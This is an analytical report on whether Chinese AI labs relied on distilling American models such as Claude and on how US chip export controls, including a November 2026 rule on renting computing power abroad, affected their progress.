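Anthropic's figures show heavy use of Claude, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learned from them. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts, while Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek. Moonshot saved at least some of these answers, according to Anthropic, but others may never have reached a training set. The counts also leave out conversations that labs bought from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

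The dates don't fit the claimed results very well either. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Qwen3.5 was already on Stanford HAI's lists in April, before the period covered by the count of 151 million. If Claude's answers helped the original Qwen3.5, Alibaba must have collected them before that period.

The relayed requests could also have distorted measurements of the gap, because an evaluator who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the company's own service could have received some of Claude's answers by mistake. There is no evidence that this affected a published benchmark, and CAISI avoided the risk with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running them on its own servers.

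Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check most of the attributions because the two companies hold the logs. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show that export controls have failed. These interests are a reason to seek independent evidence, but not to dismiss the logs. In February Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and Reuters' documents make the general practice hard to deny. The evidence that the exchanges took place is much stronger than the evidence that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

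#### Can a copy overtake its source?

Chinese models have mostly been several months behind the frontier, which fits imitation and independent progress with fewer chips equally well. Results on individual tests are more informative, because a lab that only imitates should stay behind the models it copies. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on one set of long programming tasks, a result that copying alone would be unlikely to produce.

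However, a model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it if the developer adds reinforcement learning. In 2025 Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's outputs, then improved it with GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. Nvidia reported a score of 76 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5 for R1. K3's better results therefore show that Moonshot added something of its own, but they don't show that it could have achieved those results without American models.

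Nvidia's model also clearly shows an American company adopting a Chinese method. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, has used GRPO for its open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their models, so it is unknown whether they use DeepSeek's ideas. But the methods adopted by Nvidia and the Allen Institute show that Chinese labs have done more than imitate.

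R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to learn from, is the best evidence that a Chinese lab could make an important advance without copying another model's reasoning. To answer suspicions about V3's pre-training text, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was available to the public. The resulting model beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. This supports DeepSeek's claim about reasoning in mathematics in early 2025, but it doesn't show where labs got their data for agentic programming in 2026, when they were under much more pressure to catch up quickly.

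On current evidence, distillation probably saved several Chinese labs time in post-training, especially in programming and tool use. It is a poor explanation for their ability to pre-train models with more than a trillion parameters. No published evidence supports the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of the labs' strategy.

### How to measure the contribution

A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would post-train two copies of one base model with the same compute, one with American models' answers and one without, and compare them on hidden tests. An independent group could do this with an open base model such as Kimi K2's, if the American providers gave permission. If the copy trained without the American answers scored three points lower on Epoch AI's index, distillation would be worth about two and a half months of progress at the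 frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of answers would show where the benefit levels off.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it has not published the size of the gain. Others could test the claim if Anthropic published the experiment, including the base model and the number of exchanges.

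Chinese labs could help answer this question by letting an independent auditor see where their post-training data came from. A list of sources would show whether Claude's answers made up 1 per cent of the data or half of it, though it would not by itself measure how much those answers improved the model. Outsiders can also compare models' mistakes, but this is less conclusive. A Chinese model that shares many of Claude's unusual errors has probably learned from Claude's text, but other people may have posted that text online.

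The American labs' countermeasures against distillation provide a rough test of how much Chinese labs depend on it. If distillation matters mainly in post-training, blocking it should slow updates to existing models first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects this, and told VOA that limits on rented computing power would hit the large pre-training runs. People familiar with Moonshot and Zhipu told Reuters that the countermeasures had already slowed both companies, and one of these people said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is accurate, Moonshot still found American outputs valuable after K3. But the United States restricted Chinese labs' access to chips abroad in November 2026, so later delays could come from the countermeasures or the chip restrictions.

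## Computing power from 2025 to the rule of November 2026

The chips that Chinese labs could legally buy changed several times after January 2025. The US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20, allowed them again and then permitted the much faster H200, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying either chip. Labs that needed more computing power rented Nvidia chips in other countries or tried Huawei's. On November 19, 2026, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the largest rentals.

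### Zhipu, the Diffusion Rule and the H20

In its last week in office, the Biden administration added Zhipu to the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send the company American technology. BIS argued that Zhipu's research helped modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said this had no factual basis and that the listing would not substantially affect its business. It released GLM-5 thirteen months later, so the listing didn't stop it from training large models, though it may have made this harder.

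BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule that week. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except a group of close allies. A buyer outside that group could have received up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed) a year without a licence, about as much as 1,700 H100s. Larger orders, including those for the data centres in Malaysia that Chinese companies used, would have counted against a national cap.

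Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). This left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, as the 2023 rule had required. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that they did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips exporters shipped in the intervening year. The 2026 guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

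In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, the chip it had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for licences. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and the authorities were urging companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

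### Permission to buy the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026 (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*). The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and 6.7 times as fast as the H20, and its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

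The rule itself, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, while Nvidia's newer B200 has 36,000 and remained barred. An exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

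- sales to China would not delay orders from American customers;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory would check the chips' performance before export.

The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

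Approval brought few chips at first. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were negligible. Deliveries then rose, and in the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That is about 89,000 chips at an assumed price of $27,000 each. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

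Beijing was at least partly responsible for the low numbers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. *The Information* had reported in July that officials might allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips.

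The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, almost seven times the licensed sales that quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, intermediaries may have obtained some of them elsewhere, or the figure may be too high.

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than their government let in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a much weaker Nvidia chip that the export rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

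### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not import certain chips could still rent them in foreign data centres. BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not an export. The large internet companies were already renting on a large scale by January 2025. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

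Three gigawatts could power roughly two million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. That is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could have used in Malaysia, because some of the capacity served American companies, some powered ordinary servers, and much of it was not yet finished.

The figures for individual deals are firmer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 in all, for use by INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. In March 2026 the newspaper reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, these chips would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. No Chinese lab is known to have made a run that large.

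Labs differ a good deal in how much computing power they rent. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. In 2025, the *Financial Times* described DeepSeek as an exception among the leading labs because it trained inside China, on Nvidia chips it had collected before the bans.

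DeepSeek may also have had newer chips. US officials have claimed that both DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, describes a study reporting that numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models suggest training on Blackwells. If the method is sound, it can identify the type of chip but not its location, so the pattern would be consistent with a lab legally renting chips abroad.

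### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Its main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in one package. The table compares it with Nvidia's chips, using the speeds Huawei has announced for Ascend.

| Chip | TPP | Speed relative to the H100 | Position in China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
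| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 15% | US licence needed; Beijing discouraged purchases |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 100% | licensed sales, stopped by November |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 227% | banned |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 341% | banned |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 79% | made for the Chinese market |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 51% | made for the Chinese market |

The 950PR, which Huawei scheduled for early 2026, has a lower TPP than the 910C, but it supports 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the older chip did not, and uses memory that Huawei designed itself. To make up for slower chips, Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910C chips and computes about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips, but SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses almost four times as much electricity.

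#### How many Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. Much of the difference may come from dies that Huawei already had. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced nearly three million of them for a Chinese company that appears to have been buying for Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved party can show otherwise.

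Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. If each die were half as fast as a 910C, 1.6 million would total about 10 billion TPP. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong total 9.5 billion. By these figures, Beijing was holding back nearly as much computing power as Huawei hoped to produce all year.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep Huawei below its target, since the United States restricted exports of that memory in December 2024. SemiAnalysis expected China's main producer, CXMT, to make enough in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. Huawei would need its stockpile or its own memory for the rest.

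#### DeepSeek's failed run

A chip's rated speed is a poor guide to how well it trains a model, because training also depends on software, the links between chips and thousands of chips working for weeks without a fault. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on them but kept running into technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to its office, but DeepSeek still did not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The newspaper's sources said this was the main reason DeepSeek did not release the model in May, and that slow data labelling also contributed. People in the industry complained of unstable chips, slow connections and inferior software.

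#### What has been trained on Ascend

Huawei had more success with its own models. In May 2025 its engineers described training Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They reached 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek-V3 has almost as many active parameters, and DeepSeek's published figures imply about 1,540 tokens per second on each H800, more than six times Huawei's rate per chip. Some of the difference is because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers, and Huawei probably used a chip older than the 910C. At Huawei's speed, training the published version of Pangu Ultra MoE on its roughly 19 trillion tokens would take about 150 days.

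iFlytek and the state-owned operator China Telecom have also trained language models on Ascend chips, and in January 2026 Zhipu released an image generator, GLM-Image, that it said it had trained entirely on them. Some news reports made the same claim about GLM-5, but Zhipu's technical documents mainly describe adapting that model to run on Chinese chips. Of the labs near the frontier, none has published convincing evidence that it pre-trained a flagship language model entirely on Chinese hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the performance of models trained that way would be "the real benchmark going forward".

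Using Ascend chips also carries a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using them "risks violating" US export rules, because Huawei may have used American technology without a licence to make them. The risk matters little to a company that operates only in China, but it could deter foreign data centres from buying the chips.

### How much computing power each country has

By any published estimate, the United States has several times as much AI computing power as China. In Epoch AI's survey of large computing clusters, published in 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China had 15 per cent. The survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese owners often keep their clusters secret, so the true shares could be quite different.

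Estimates of new chips show a larger difference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated in December 2025 that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's total output would equal about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. Both sources oppose selling advanced chips to China, but their estimates rest largely on published specifications and production forecasts that others can check.

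One of these figures describes the machines already installed and the others describe a year's production, so they don't conflict. The ratio of five to one is therefore the better guide to the stock in 2025, and it had probably grown by late 2026. None of the figures measures what Chinese labs can use. A B200 that ByteDance rents in Malaysia is in neither China's total nor America's when chips are counted by location, and American labs need much of their computing power to serve customers.

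### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Its central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

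The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If the operator of a foreign data centre starts using them above the threshold for a Chinese customer, it needs a licence, as National Law Review (2026) explains. A lab cannot avoid the limit by dividing its work among several data centres, because those that share workloads count as one, even if only a digital network connects them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a foreign company that rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

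Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not say who owns its clients, the rule presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

#### What 12 million TPP can train

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s or H200s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed the threshold. Fewer B300s are needed because the B300 gets its highest TPP with 4-bit numbers. It is no faster than the B200 for 16-bit training, so 223 B300s provide about a third less computing power for that purpose than 334 B200s.

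Take 750 H100s, which are just under the limit. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, which computes as fast as the H100:

2,788,000 / 750 ≈ 3,717 hours ≈ 155 days.

So a lab could still train a model like V3 abroad in about five months without its provider needing a licence. Larger runs become impractical. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s perform

750 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second.

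At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 13 months and one of 10^26 would take more than ten years. A run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the higher estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training, would take almost two years. A lab could rent 750 chips at each of several unconnected data centres and use them for experiments or to run finished models, but not for a single large training run. The Chinese companies' existing deals exceed the limit, INF Tech's 2,300 chips by about sevenfold and the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to use by more than a hundredfold.

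#### Licences, exceptions and legal doubts

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not set out the factors BIS will consider, or what happens to an operator that applies but still has no licence when the 90 days end.

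The threshold does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. This should help ByteDance with TikTok's feed but not with its language models. The rule as written also does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese lab could in principle rent those chips, though it would have to trust a provider that US authorities can easily supervise.

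BIS also introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the user is. American companies that report their shipments are exempt. BIS considers the risk of smuggling through these countries higher than normal. The rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, although the new threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive each year without a licence.

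The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on renting, and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS now also argues that the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Lawyers at the National Law Review mocked this as a ban that had supposedly gone unnoticed for three years. A court could find that BIS exceeded its powers, but until then a data centre that ignores the rule risks losing its supply of American chips.

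### The first reported delays

The most detailed account of the effects is a late November Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, that relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. One of them said Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Zhipu then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay its release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

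Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at its usual pace the next major model would come in January 2027. One person said the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, and estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. The same person thought chips available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe, where the same threshold applies, and has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

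The rule can't have caused the first part of Zhipu's delay, because GLM-5.5 was due in the same month the rule took effect and existing providers could carry on until February. The sources partly blame the American labs' measures against distillation. Moonshot's estimate depends on a complete loss of access, which case-by-case licences or rentals below the threshold might prevent. Neither company had publicly confirmed the delays. The most senior person to comment openly was Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

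If K4 arrives in mid-2027 and no Chinese lab has improved on K3 by that time, the lag on Epoch AI's index will have reached about 16 months, the longest since 2023. This is a pessimistic case, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu will probably release new models before then.

### Did the controls slow Chinese labs?

Chinese labs had less computing power than they wanted. They paid three times the earlier price for H200 servers, ordered millions of weaker chips, and moved training abroad at extra cost and risk. DeepSeek lost months on chips it might never have tried if Nvidia's had been freely available, though officials had also pressed it to use them.

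The size of DeepSeek's training runs fits the same explanation. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used 2.9 times as much compute for V4 Pro as for V3, released 16 months earlier. If it had kept to Epoch AI's long-run trend for frontier models, a fourfold to fivefold increase each year, it would have used six to nine times as much. American labs did not keep to that trend either, since Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is well below its estimate for Grok 3. But DeepSeek probably had less choice than they did about using less compute.

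The main evidence on the other side is that the lag did not grow. It was about 14 months when DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, and most estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months. If Dario Amodei is right that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, a lab with equally good methods but a fifth of its rival's compute should be 14 months behind, and a lab with a tenth should be 20 months behind. A six-month lag would correspond to having half the rival's compute.

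Chinese labs therefore did much better than one would expect from the national totals. They may have used more compute than the totals include, by renting it or buying smuggled chips. They may also have concentrated their compute on fewer models, found better methods, or saved work by learning from American models and research. Only some of these explanations count against export controls. If a lab kept up because it rented B200s in Malaysia, the controls had a gap, and the lab's success doesn't show what would have happened without it. The rule of November 2026 is the first serious attempt to close that gap.

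#### Did scarcity make the labs more efficient?

Some critics of the controls argue that the chip shortage led Chinese labs to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's software for the H800's slow links supports this, and GLM-5.4 would be another example if Zhipu's claims about it hold up. But no published study shows that the shortage helped Chinese labs overall. It did so only if the labs would not have found these methods with more chips, and if the methods were worth more than the missing computing power.

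#### Did the controls create a rival to Nvidia?

Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Kessler made a similar argument for the H200, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The controls did give Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. DeepSeek and Zhipu now work with Huawei to adapt their systems to Ascend chips, and Chan thinks labs that have already adapted will have a head start under the new rule.

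However, Huawei began selling its first large training chip in 2019 and trained PanGu-α on it in 2021, before any general US restriction on AI chips. The events of 2026 also count against Huang's argument. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out, so selling better chips did not end China's drive for self-reliance. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A defender of sales could reply that Beijing refused because earlier bans had taught it not to depend on American suppliers. Either way, China's own policy caused part of the 2026 shortage, and that part should not be counted as an effect of US controls.

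The controls probably slowed Chinese labs, but by less than the difference in chips would suggest. The effect was probably larger in 2025 and 2026 than before, when stockpiles of older chips were enough for training runs. The controls also sped up the development of Chinese chips, which by late 2026 had not yet replaced Nvidia's for training the best models. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can do so. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, while China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

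The new rule should produce better evidence of whether access to foreign chips has been important, because it affects some labs more than others. If that access has been important, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek after February 2027, provided that BIS enforces the rule and grants few licences. If they all slow down equally, measures against distillation or a general chip shortage in China would be a more likely cause.
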